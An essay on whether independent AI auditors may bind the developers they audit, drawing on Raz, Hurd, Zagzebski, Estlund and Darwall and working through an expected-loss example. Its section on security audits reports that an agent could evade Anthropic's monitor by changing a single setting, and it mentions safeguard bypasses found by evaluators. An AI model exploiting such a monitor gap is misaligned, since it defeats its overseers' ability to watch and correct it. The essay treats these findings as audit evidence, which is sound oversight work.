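# When Independent AI Auditors May Bind the Developers They Audit

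## What AI auditors do and what it means for a finding to bind

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, then decide for themselves whether to release them. An AI audit is an outside party's examination of a developer's models, safety practices or compliance with rules, ending in a report. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two other companies signed a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Agreeing to work with an auditor does not settle when, if ever, the auditor has the right to overrule the developer if they disagree. That question belongs to moral and political philosophy as much as to law.

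Suppose a developer has set a release date for a new model. Its staff have spent weeks trying to get the model to help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards stopped nearly every attempt. An outside auditor, with a week's access to the same model, finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards about one time in five. The developer accepts the result but thinks the answers that get through are of little use to anyone but a trained biologist, that it can catch suspicious accounts, and that it can patch the weakness after launch. The auditor thinks the weakness is serious and that release should wait until someone has tested the patch. Both are competent and sincere, and they have the same data. As things stand, the developer releases the model on schedule.

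The case is invented but plausible. The Decoder reported in 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found a way past a model's safeguards. The developer then changed the safeguards, and the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked.

### How developers judge their own models

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of developers, describes two stages in a typical framework, both led by internal teams. A team first measures what the model can do in dangerous areas such as biology or hacking. If the model crosses a threshold set in advance, the developer adds safeguards, then assesses whether they work and "whether the residual risk is acceptable" for going ahead.

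That last step differs from the others because it requires a judgment that tests can't settle. Tests can measure how often a model refuses a request, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how one weighs possible harm to strangers against the benefits of release. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, for instance, OpenAI reported that outside testers had helped look for gaps in the safeguards, and also argued that broad access would help defenders find and fix security holes before attackers could use them. That argument about benefits may well be sound, but OpenAI itself weighed those benefits against the risks.

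Developers usually publish their conclusions in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model's capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and then its safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the central passage, in which the company writes "we determined" that both new models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Anthropic used similar language in May 2025, when it wrote that, "informed by the testing", it had decided to deploy Claude Opus 4.

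Outsiders do only some of this testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to whoever ran them and found that 68% were internal. The frameworks also largely let developers decide when to involve outsiders. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it does so "when available and feasible".

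### What outside auditors examine

People in the field also use the terms third-party assessment, evaluation and verification, which CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats as closely related. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "audit" for rigorous checking of a developer's claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. This is more demanding than most current practice.

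*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by whether they examine the model, the developer's security or its governance. Model audits are the most familiar. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for their usefulness in biological attacks, received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its staff tried several versions of the model, including one with the external filters switched off to see what the model itself would refuse. In a test about evading the screening meant to stop dangerous orders, that version rarely refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a changed version that refused every request. Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection, not in the product customers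 would use.

Security audits examine the controls around the model, including protection against theft and, increasingly, the monitors that watch the developer's own AI agents at work. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system from the inside. One flaw was that the monitor covered only traffic labeled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could avoid monitoring entirely by changing a single setting. An outsider with access only to the finished model would probably never find such a flaw.

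Governance audits examine who decides on a release, what information those people have, and whether warnings reach them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that auditors sit in on meetings, because a company may not make decisions the way its written process describes.

An auditor may also check compliance by comparing what the developer did with what it committed to in its safety framework. This can involve any of the three objects, but it is narrower than assessing whether the model is safe. A developer can break a strict framework without endangering anyone or comply perfectly with a weak one.

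Whatever is being audited, Stein and colleagues divide the work into designing the audit, collecting evidence and judging the evidence, and a dispute can start at any of these stages. Anthropic has warned that results can change with details as small as whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended. In a post quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". In the Tuesday case, the two sides accept the test and the evidence but disagree about how to judge that evidence.

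### Findings, recommendations and directives

An auditor's finding is a claim about what is true, such as "the safeguard fails one time in five." A recommendation is advice, such as "we advise you to delay the release." A directive is an instruction to act, such as "you must delay the release." The developer is free to refuse a recommendation but not a directive. Wording alone doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because "the developer should delay" can be advice from one person and an order from another.

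At present, the developer nearly always decides whether to act on an auditor's finding. The audit reports that Brundage and colleagues propose would contain conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Charnock and colleagues, who want far more intrusive audits than exist today, would have developers publish the recommendations they intend to adopt and their reasons for declining the rest, which assumes that they may decline. METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a flaw. Charnock and colleagues would add one, passing serious unresolved concerns up to a senior employee, then to the board and in extreme cases to a government. This would bring the finding to someone who can order the developer to act, but would not give the auditor that power.

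Developers can act on an auditor's advice even when the auditor has no power over them. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one of the bugs METR found, and OpenAI changed its model after hearing from SecureBio. In 2025 an outside evaluator advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or internally. Anthropic had noticed much the same behavior in its own tests, and the model it released was a later version. These episodes are encouraging, but we can learn little about auditors' authority from them because neither developer resisted. We can learn whether a finding binds only when the developer thinks it is wrong, or thinks it is right but not worth a delay.

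In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 outside findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, it could find no specific and proportionate public response from the company, though companies may have acted on some without saying so. The study also looked for any effect on policy from 211 adverse findings. It documented an effect for 40 of them, and binding action in one case.

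### The doctor and the judge

The philosophical distinction between theoretical and practical authority closely fits this situation. A theoretical authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains, is someone whose judgement is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority is someone whose directive is a reason to act.

A doctor is the standard example of theoretical authority. If your doctor tells you that you have an infection, you have a good reason to believe it, probably a better one than your own opinion. Refusing the antibiotics may be foolish, but it isn't disobedience. Now suppose a judge orders you to pay your neighbor $5,000, and you are convinced that the judge misread the contract. Even if you are right, you have to pay unless you win an appeal. The order gave you a new duty. If it were only evidence of what you owed, you could set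 it aside on finding better evidence.

AI auditors are for now treated as theoretical authorities, like doctors, who supply evidence about what is true. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes their work as supplying "additional evidence for claims" about capabilities and safeguards. Saying that an audit finding should bind means that the auditor should sometimes have a judge's authority, so that the developer has to comply with the finding.

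According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that practical authority is incoherent, and that even governments are at best experts on the duties people already have. On that view, an auditor who says "you have a duty to delay" can report a duty but not create one, so the only question is how reliable auditors are. The view is simple, but it makes it hard to explain why a judge's mistaken order should count for anything.

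### What "binding" adds to good advice

A binding directive creates a duty to comply even if the developer disagrees on the merits. Philosophers say such a directive gives a "content-independent" reason to act, because its force comes from who issued it rather than what it says. For example, a driver on a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour has a duty to obey it even if she believes, perhaps correctly, that 60 would be just as safe there.

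An auditor with binding power must sometimes be able to bind the developer even when the auditor is mistaken. If instructions were binding only when correct, somebody would have to decide which ones were correct. If the developer decided, it would follow the instructions it agreed with and reject the others, which is how it treats advice. Anyone who wants to give auditors binding power therefore has to accept that they may wrongly delay a useful model.

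An auditor's power to bind can be limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager who can assign employees tasks even when another way of working would be more efficient, but whose authority may not extend to dangerous or immoral tasks. An auditor could likewise make binding decisions on whether a safeguard meets a published standard but have no authority over prices or research strategy. Its decisions could also be open to appeal, as a judge's are.

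Binding force also differs from pressure. If insurers refused to cover developers with bad audits, developers would do as auditors asked out of prudence, whether or not they had a duty to. Philosophers speak of de facto authority where people generally obey, many because they believe, perhaps falsely, that whoever is in charge has a right to be obeyed. Legal power is different again. A statute or contract can penalize developers for ignoring an auditor, and a legislature could in principle give that power to a firm with no competent staff. Legitimate authority is morally justified, so those subject to it have a duty to comply. AI auditors currently have little practical or legal power over developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and SecureBio agreed to five business days with an earlier OpenAI model but got four.

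### Being right and having the right to decide

Even if the auditor in the Tuesday case is right that the release should wait, that alone does not entitle the auditor to decide whether it waits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the legal philosopher Lea Brilmayer. The chair of a board proposes a date for a meeting and asks for objections, and the board agrees by staying silent. If a window washer swung in and made the same proposal, the board's silence would not be agreement. The proposal would be just as sensible, but the window washer holds no office that gives silence that meaning.

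A hobbyist who finds the same flaw in a developer's safeguards as an auditor, and posts it online, is just as correct. If only the auditor can bind the developer, that power must come from something other than being correct.

This point also applies to developers. A developer that argues its tests were better than the auditor's gives a reason to believe its conclusion, but does not show that it has the right to decide. It may have that right because it owns the model or because no law has taken the decision away, but either reason would apply equally if its tests were poor.

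An auditor's authority to bind a developer could come from three main sources. The first is expertise. If the auditor understands the risks better, the developer may do better by deferring than by trusting its own judgement, which is roughly the test that the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed for authority in general. The second is impartiality, since the developer profits from the release and so is a judge in its own case, while an independent auditor is not. The third is institutional role, where a law or an agreement has given this auditor, rather than a hobbyist who tests the same model, the job of settling the matter. An opposing view holds that none of these is enough when the auditor is a private body. On this view, knowledge and impartiality make an auditor worth listening to, a contract covers only what the parties agreed to, and the power to stop a release to protect the public belongs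 to institutions that answer to the public.

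## Raz's test of whether the developer does better by deferring

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wanted to explain how anyone could have a duty to follow another person's judgment instead of their own. He argued that acting on your own view is sometimes a bad way of doing what you ought to do, and that someone may have authority over you if you would do better by following their directives. He called this the service conception of authority, because an authority has to help people act on reasons they already have. Raz was responding to the anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolff held that rational people must always act on their own view of right and wrong, so obeying an order simply because it is an order always breaks a duty.

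Raz set out the theory in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he modified parts of it and admitted that it relied on very few ideas and might look too thin. He wrote mostly about governments and law. Nobody seems to have applied the theory to AI auditors in detail, so applying it to them means extending his claims in ways he might not have accepted.

### The arbitrator and the auditor

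In Raz's main example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. Each has reasons on their side, such as what the contract says or who did the work. The arbitrator weighs these reasons and announces a decision, which both people then have to follow. They shouldn't weigh the decision alongside the contract and the work, because it already takes those reasons into account and they would be counting them twice.

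Under Raz's "dependence thesis", an authority's directives should rest on "reasons which already independently apply to the subjects". Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that an authority may also consider things like its own bureaucratic needs, provided it acts primarily on its subjects' reasons. So an auditor could set a deadline that suits its staff, but it could not delay a release to help a rival company or to build its own reputation.

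The dependence thesis also requires weighing a model's benefits against its dangers, which auditors mostly don't do at present. An auditor that has spent a week looking for weaknesses has learned almost nothing about how many security holes the model would help people fix. The auditor could study the benefits too, or someone else could do the weighing in advance, such as by writing a standard that forbids release if a biology safeguard fails more than once in fifty attempts. The auditor would then only have to measure the failure rate, and its finding would become a directive under the standard.

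The "normal justification thesis" is Raz's test of who has authority. Raz says the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Whether an auditor passes therefore depends on how well the developer would do alone, as well as on how good the auditor is. Because the thesis says "likely", the test concerns how well the developer would do over many decisions, so a mistaken directive can still bind.

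If the auditor passes Raz's test, its directive replaces the developer's own weighing of the reasons, which Raz called pre-emption. The directive gives the developer a reason to do as it says and an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If an auditor with authority tells the developer whose safeguard failed one time in five to wait, the developer may no longer release the model on the ground that it can patch the weakness after launch, even if that is a good reason.

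The exclusion still allows the developer to believe that the auditor is wrong and to publish its reasons. The developer can also delay because it has come to think delay wise. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, reports Raz's clarification that exclusionary reasons do not rule out reasons in favor of what the directive requires. Placani explains that the exclusion can defeat even very weighty reasons within the authority's jurisdiction, but no reason outside it, however trivial. Suppose the developer learns during the delay that criminals are using a flaw in its older model to get into hospital networks, and that the new model would fix the flaw. If nobody expected the auditor to consider anything like that, the developer can still take it into account.

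In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz uses error rates to argue that a directive should replace the judgment of the person it binds instead of just counting heavily. Suppose an auditor makes fewer mistakes than the developer. If the developer follows the auditor only when they agree, its record stays the same. If it gives the auditor's view some extra weight, it will change its mind in a few close cases and its record will improve a little. Without other information about who is right in a given case, it can match the auditor's record only by deferring every time.

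Raz added an "independence condition" for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man who should pick his own friends even if government psychologists could pick better ones for him. It is less clear whether companies have any decisions like that.

### The developer's reasons include other people's safety

An auditor that serves a developer in Raz's sense helps it do what it has reason to do, whereas a consultant's job is to get the client what the client wants. Kirby describes Raz as a realist about reasons, meaning that someone can have a reason to do a thing whether or not they believe it or care. The reasons people have include their duties to others. For example, people have reason to pay a fair share toward public goods, and a tax authority can serve them by working out an efficient and fair system for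 doing so, even though it makes them poorer.

A developer likewise has a duty not to expose strangers to serious danger, even if no customer or shareholder cares. An auditor that stops a profitable but dangerous release helps the developer do what it already ought to do. Developers don't really dispute this duty. Their safety frameworks commit them to assessing whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which would make little sense if only profit counted.

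The duty also answers part of an objection from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who pointed out that a good financial adviser has no right to give clients orders. A developer is not free to neglect other people's safety in the way that clients are free to neglect their own money.

The developer also has reasons other than safety to consider. Users who would benefit from a model have an interest in its release, as do the company's employees and investors. An auditor that blocked every release would prevent all the dangerous ones but still fail Raz's test, because it would serve those people badly.

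### A worked example

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that one model in ten is unsafe, meaning that a well-informed and impartial person would hold it back. The developer catches 60% of the unsafe models and wrongly stops 2% of the safe ones. The auditor catches 80% of the unsafe models but wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. Deferring means the auditor's decision replaces the developer's in every case.

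Of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. In the last column, a wrongful stop counts as one unit of loss, and releasing an unsafe model is assumed to count as 50.

| Who decides | Unsafe models released | Safe models stopped | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 40 | 18 | 2,018 |
| Auditor | 20 | 90 | 1,090 |

The expected loss per model is therefore 2.02 if the developer decides and 1.09 if the auditor does:

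Developer: (0.1 × 0.4 × 50) + (0.9 × 0.02) = 2.018

Auditor: (0.1 × 0.2 × 50) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 1.09

On these numbers, the developer does better by deferring, even though the auditor makes nearly twice as many mistakes, 110 compared with the developer's 58. More than half of the models the auditor stops are safe. A developer could truthfully complain about this and still be wrong to conclude that it should ignore the auditor. Raz's argument about error rates works here only if errors are weighted by the harm they cause.

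The figure of 50 is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. Deferring prevents 20 unsafe releases but causes 72 extra wrongful stops, so the developer does better by deferring as long as an unsafe release is more than 72/20, or 3.6, times as bad as a wrongful stop. Someone who puts the ratio at 10 and someone who puts it at 1,000 could both agree that the developer should defer.

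The choice of whose losses to count matters much more. Suppose the developer bears all the losses from a wrongful stop, in sales and in competitive position, but only 5% of the harm from an unsafe release, because strangers bear the rest. For the developer, an unsafe release is then only 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful stop. Its private loss over 1,000 models is 118 if it decides for itself and 140 if it defers. The developer now does better by deciding for itself, even though both parties are as accurate as before.

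The reversal happens whenever the developer bears less than 7.2% of the harm. Wrongful stops also harm users, so the developer may bear only half of the loss they cause. The reversal would then happen only if its share of the harm were below 3.6%. In both cases, a developer could accept every number in the table and still sincerely report that deferring left it worse off. That report would not show that deferring fails Raz's test, which measures how well the developer acts on all its reasons, including the harm to strangers.

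Deferring to a suspicious auditor is also harder to justify when unsafe models are rare. If one model in a hundred is unsafe, deferring prevents 2 unsafe releases per 1,000 models and causes about 79 extra wrongful stops, so the ratio has to exceed 39.6 for deferring to be better. If one in two hundred is unsafe, the ratio has to exceed 79.6, so at a ratio of 50 the developer should keep its own judgment.

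The example omits some things that would matter in practice. It treats every unsafe model as equally bad, though one disaster could outweigh hundreds of minor failures. It also assumes that both parties remain as accurate after the auditor's decisions become binding, though a developer might then test less carefully or share less information. And it requires the developer to release any model the auditor passes, even when the developer's own staff want to stop it, whereas a veto would still let the developer hold the model back.

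### Authority over some developers and some questions

On Raz's theory, an authority can bind one person but not another under the same law. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he suggests that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, but might still be subject to it on everything else.

The same auditor would similarly have authority over some developers and not others. Suppose a second developer catches 75% of unsafe models and wrongly stops 3% of safe ones. Over 1,000 models, it releases 25 unsafe ones and stops 27 safe ones. Deferring to the auditor would prevent only 5 unsafe releases and cause 63 extra wrongful stops, so the developer does better by deferring only if the ratio is above 12.6. A third developer catches 85% and wrongly stops 2%. It is more accurate than the auditor on both measures, so it should never defer, however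 bad an unsafe release would be.

Authority varies by subject too. An auditor with biologists on its staff might judge biological safeguards better than a developer does but know much less about protecting a model from theft. Under Raz's test, the auditor would then have authority over the safeguards but not over the theft protection. If the developer later hired a first-rate biology team, the auditor might lose its authority over the safeguards, even if its own judgment were as good as before.

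This flexibility is attractive but hard to apply, because every developer would like the pharmacologist's exemption. If a law bound only developers with poor judgment, someone would have to decide which ones those were, and each developer could offer plenty of evidence in its own favor. Most laws therefore apply to everyone in a category. Raz accepted that this leaves a gap between the authority claimed in law and the authority that can be justified, and he doubted that states had all the authority they claimed.

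Part of the gap may close when coordination matters. Raz thought the ability to secure coordination was a major, perhaps the main, source of political authorities' legitimacy. Suppose two developers would both like to wait for better safeguards, but each fears the other will release first. If both must follow the same auditor, each can wait without falling behind the other. Even the developer with the better judgment gains from this, since its judgment about safety gives it no control over its rival. But a developer gets this benefit only if the auditor also binds its rival.

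Raz's test also doesn't fit his own example of an arbitrator as neatly as one might expect. In *Authority, Arbitration and the Claims of the Law*, Vinx (2007) argues that the normal justification thesis fails to explain how the law can meaningfully claim the authority of an arbitrator. One reason might be that an arbitrator has to bind both sides, including one whose judgment is better than the arbitrator's. If the decision bound only a side with worse judgment than the arbitrator's, each side would claim that its own judgment was better, and the dispute would continue. If both sides agreed in advance to accept the decision, that can explain why they have to comply, but an auditor and a developer may have no such agreement.

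### Hurd's objection that deferring is irrational

Hurd's *Challenging Authority* (1991) starts with a driver waiting at a red light at two in the morning, who can see clearly that the road is empty and that it would be safe to go. Hurd argues that acting because someone told you to, rather than because the balance of reasons favors it, is practically the definition of irrationality. If so, pre-emption can't be part of good reasoning, for drivers or for AI developers.

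Defenders of Raz reply that it is sometimes reasonable not to act on your own assessment. Raz's example is someone who receives a complicated business offer at the end of an exhausting day and has to answer before midnight. The offer looks good, but she knows she makes bad decisions when tired, so she turns it down. On Raz's account, her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on the balance of reasons as she sees it.

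Hurd thinks this misdescribes the case. The woman's tiredness is evidence that she has probably missed something, so it changes what she should believe about the offer. Once she has adjusted her beliefs, she can act on the balance of reasons without excluding any. Likewise, a developer under pressure to launch should trust its own optimism less and the auditor's finding more, and then do whatever seems best overall. The auditor would be giving it evidence, as a doctor does, and the developer wouldn't need orders from anyone.

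This is a powerful objection, and the worked example partly supports it. Suppose the developer and the auditor err independently. In about 120 of the 1,000 cases, the auditor will want to stop a model that the developer wants to release. Only 32 of those models are unsafe, so the developer will be right almost three times in four. But releasing all 120 would lose 1,600 units, while stopping them all would lose about 88. A developer that treated the auditor purely as a source of evidence and calculated correctly would therefore stop all of them, just as an obedient developer would.

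The trouble is that the developer's staff make this calculation, and their judgment is what is in question. In each of the 120 cases, they will have some specific reason to think that this model is one of the 88 safe ones. If they overrule the auditor half the time and are no better than chance at choosing when, they will release 16 unsafe models and still wrongly stop 44 safe ones, for a loss of 844 instead of the 88 they would lose by always deferring. But if they were good at choosing, they could beat the auditor's record, and it would be foolish to forbid them to try.

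So Hurd is right that self-doubt doesn't by itself create a duty to obey. Pre-emption makes sense where a developer is bad at judging when to overrule an auditor, as well as at judging models. That seems likely under commercial pressure, but it is a factual claim that could be false of some developers.

Raz also denied that following an authority means ignoring absurd mistakes. He distinguished clear mistakes from large ones, using the example of adding a long column of numbers. If exactly one of the numbers is a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong, though it may be wrong by very little. A total that is off by thousands may look right until someone adds the column again. People can set aside clear mistakes without redoing the authority's work, so an exception for them doesn't bring back the deliberation that the authority was meant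 to replace.

The developer could ignore a directive that rested on a clear mistake, such as the auditor testing last month's version of the model or reporting a 20% failure rate in its summary when its own data show 2%. The developer could not ignore a directive on the ground that the dangerous answers would help only a trained biologist. That may be true, and the auditor may have made a large mistake, but nobody can tell without going through the whole argument again.

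Raz's exception for clear mistakes is open to abuse, since a developer that badly wants to launch will judge many mistakes to be clear. One safeguard would be to write down in advance what counts as a clear mistake, such as testing the wrong model or misreporting a figure, and to have someone else rule on disputes. Similarly, in Raz's arbitrator example, the parties may ignore a decision if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turned up.

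### Whether the developer can know that the auditor is better

An auditor must be better than the developer, and it must be possible to find that out. In 2006 Raz wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable" to their subjects. If a developer couldn't tell a good auditor from a bad one, deferring would improve its decisions only by luck.

Kirby asks whether the subject must actually believe that the authority passes the test, and finds support for both answers in Raz's writings. If belief is necessary, a developer can escape an auditor's authority by refusing to believe in it, and has a financial incentive to do so. It seems better to require only that the developer could find out through reasonable inquiry. Raz thought that more important matters call for more inquiry, so a developer should be willing to make some effort when its model might help someone make a weapon. A developer that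 refused to let anyone compare its judgment with the auditor's could not reasonably use its ignorance of the result as an excuse.

Placani doubts that people can know that Raz's conditions hold, even when they inquire. One of her arguments relies on the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. For example, a scientist can use a theory as a working assumption without thinking it true. Placani argues that, similarly, learning that you would do better by treating someone's directives as binding gives you a reason to act as if they had authority, but not a reason to believe that they do.

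Raz has a fairly good answer. On his view, a duty to obey is just a certain kind of reason to do as directed and to set competing reasons aside. If the developer has that reason, there is no further fact about authority for it to discover. Those who think authority must involve something more, such as a right to demand obedience, won't accept this. But the developer should delay the release on either view.

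Placani's worry about vagueness is harder to answer. People may be unable to settle whether following an authority improves their conduct, because it is unclear what the best conduct would have been. The worked example hid this problem by stipulating which models were unsafe. In practice, nobody could fill in the table by observing outcomes. A model that causes no disaster may have been safe or just lucky, and if an auditor stops a model, nobody can observe whether it would have been harmless.

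In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) writes about possible superintelligent rulers, not auditors, but points out that under Raz's theory subjects must be able to assess an authority's track record, even if they don't understand its reasoning. For rare and severe harms, there is almost no track record to assess.

A developer could also get some of the evidence by planting known flaws in test versions of its models and having its own team and the auditor look for them without knowing where they are. It would need about 80 planted flaws to have a good chance of telling a team that finds 60% of flaws from one that finds 80%. That would be a lot of work but well within the means of a large AI company. The test could include sound versions too, to measure how often each side raises a false alarm.

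Such a test would show who was better at finding weaknesses like the planted ones, but little about who was better at deciding how much danger is acceptable, because nobody can plant the correct answer to that. It is therefore much easier to tell whether an auditor has authority on whether a safeguard meets a fixed standard than on whether the world is better off with the model released. The dispute in the biology case is mostly about the second kind of question, since it concerns how serious the failure rate is. A standard written in advance would turn it into the first kind, though somebody would need the authority to write the standard.

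### Whether a company has autonomy to protect

The independence condition exists mainly to protect personal autonomy. Kirby explains that, for Raz, autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world", who shape what is valuable in their lives by choosing projects and relationships. That is why people should choose their own friends even if they will choose badly. It is hard to see how a company could have this interest, since it has no life to shape.

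If it has none, the independence condition seems to place no limits on who can have authority over a company. A better-run competitor might make better decisions about hiring, prices and office space, but nobody thinks this would give it the authority to issue orders. Perhaps, then, Raz's theory works only for people and shouldn't be applied to companies.

A less drastic answer is that a company usually has no duty to set the best price or hire the best applicant. It is allowed to make these choices badly, much as an investor is allowed to ignore good financial advice, so it has no duty to defer to a more skilled competitor. Companies also consist of people who do have autonomy. The founders of an AI company may care a great deal about building a certain kind of model, and its researchers may care as much about pursuing an idea that everyone else thinks is hopeless. Their interest in making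 these choices for themselves is a reason to keep auditors out of research strategy.

The value of deciding for oneself is a poor reason to let a developer decide how much danger other people must live with. A man choosing his friends mostly bears the results himself, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm had no part in creating it, and they have lives and projects of their own. Whatever one thinks about the autonomy of companies, Raz's independence condition gives a developer little protection on severe risks to outsiders.

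There may be better reasons than autonomy for leaving some safety decisions to developers. A company that always defers may stop looking hard for problems, and in a few years it may have nobody left who could notice an auditor's mistake. If every company defers to the same auditor, a weakness that the auditor misses will get through everywhere. These effects might make decisions worse in the long run, so they count under the normal justification thesis, along with the error rates. The worked example leaves them out, and they could be large enough to change its result.

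Raz did not think that meeting both conditions was always enough to make authority legitimate. Placani notes that he left room for other moral considerations. Several of Raz's critics think these include standing, because the person whose orders would do you the most good may still have no right to give them.

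## Expertise as the ground of authority

The case for letting expert auditors bind developers starts with the fact that some people are much better than others at answering the technical questions a dangerous release raises. One such question is whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen, and the company's good intentions don't change the answer. An evaluator that tests models from several developers can try an attack on one company's model because it worked on another's, while a developer mostly sees its own. A METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system found a way around it that Anthropic's own staff had presumably missed.

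If the auditor is the better judge, a developer that prefers its own opinion looks like a patient who overrules a cardiologist after reading two articles about the heart. The developer's choice is worse, because its mistakes may kill other people.

### Letting an expert settle what to believe

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) develops one part of this argument by extending Raz's account of authority from action to belief. McMyler explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014) that, for Zagzebski, an expert's belief can replace your own reasons for believing something, instead of joining them as one more piece of evidence. It does so when you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to form a belief that survives your own reflection by believing what the expert believes than by working it out yourself. Raz similarly wrote in 2009 that people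 who don't let expert advice pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence don't benefit from the advice.

Suppose a developer's tests put a safeguard's failure rate at 1% and an auditor's tests put it at 20%. A developer that treated the auditor's figure as one more piece of evidence might settle on about 10%. On Zagzebski's view, if the developer has good reason to trust the auditor's methods over its own, it should believe 20% and not lower that estimate to account for the 1%, which came from the weaker method.

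In *A vallási autoritás modern kori védelme* (2023), a Hungarian translation of her article on religious authority, Zagzebski admits that deferring may be unwise if the other person is only slightly more likely to be right, since it is hard to be sure of so small an advantage. She also says that if two experts disagree and you can't tell which is better, it may be reasonable to suspend judgment or decide on other grounds. A developer whose two auditors reported 20% and 2% would be in that position.

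McMyler doubts that beliefs alone can have authority. In one of Zagzebski's examples, you follow a group of people to a lecture because you assume they know where the room is. McMyler replies that the group hasn't told you to do or believe anything. Authority in Raz's sense is a power that people exercise through acts such as giving orders, and believing something is not such an act. He finds it more plausible that an expert has authority when she tells you something. Audit findings meet this condition, since an auditor reports them to the developer.

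But even if Zagzebski is right, the developer only has to believe the finding. In the biology case, the developer already believes that its safeguard fails one time in five, and it still wants to launch. Her argument makes the auditor a very strong theoretical authority but doesn't give it a judge's power.

### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the political philosopher David Estlund says that people too readily infer a right to command from expertise. He calls this the "expert/boss fallacy" and answers the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate, he says, comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's skill.

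Estlund's main argument is an analogy with religion. If one religion is true and those who know best should rule, then its followers should rule everyone, including people who sincerely doubt that those followers know best. Hardly anyone outside that religion would accept this. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate, the economist Bryan Caplan argued for giving economists more political power, and Estlund replied that replacing "Catholics" with "economists" did not improve the argument.

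In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says that what justifies a boss's authority is a real question and sometimes has a good answer. He thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to it is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken about other things but not the crazy or the vicious.

A developer, its rivals and its critics could all check whether an auditor measures failure rates accurately, and they might well agree. They would be much less likely to agree that the auditor knows how much danger the public should live with. Estlund wrote that a reasonable citizen could suspect highly educated voters of sharing some unnoticed trait that distorts their moral judgment. One could reasonably suspect the same of people whose job is to look for catastrophic risks, and of people who build AI models.

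A defender of auditors could say that Estlund was writing about states and citizens, and that a company objecting to an auditor because delay costs money doesn't deserve the same respect as a religious minority. That seems right, but dismissing the company's objection doesn't give the auditor authority over the company.

Expertise may matter in a less direct way. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority comes from somewhere else. If a system gives such an office to a less able person by mistake, that person has the office's authority and the abler candidate has none. A legislature that creates the job of binding auditor has good reason to pick someone competent, but even a mediocre appointee would have power over developers that a brilliant hobbyist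 lacked.

### The financial adviser

Stephen Darwall uses the example of a financial adviser to attack the idea that passing Raz's test is enough for authority. In the example, as McBride (2011) describes it in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, Darwall has good reasons to save for retirement and would do best by following an expert's instructions, treating them as orders rather than weighing them as advice. Raz's test therefore seems to give the expert authority over him. Yet if he ignores her and buys the wrong fund, he has been imprudent but has not disobeyed anyone.

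Darwall thinks the adviser lacks the standing to hold the person being advised accountable. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall, 2011), he argues that the benefits of obeying someone are the wrong kind of reason for thinking that person has authority. One of his examples is an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner might do well to treat the recording as a binding order, but does not owe the clock obedience.

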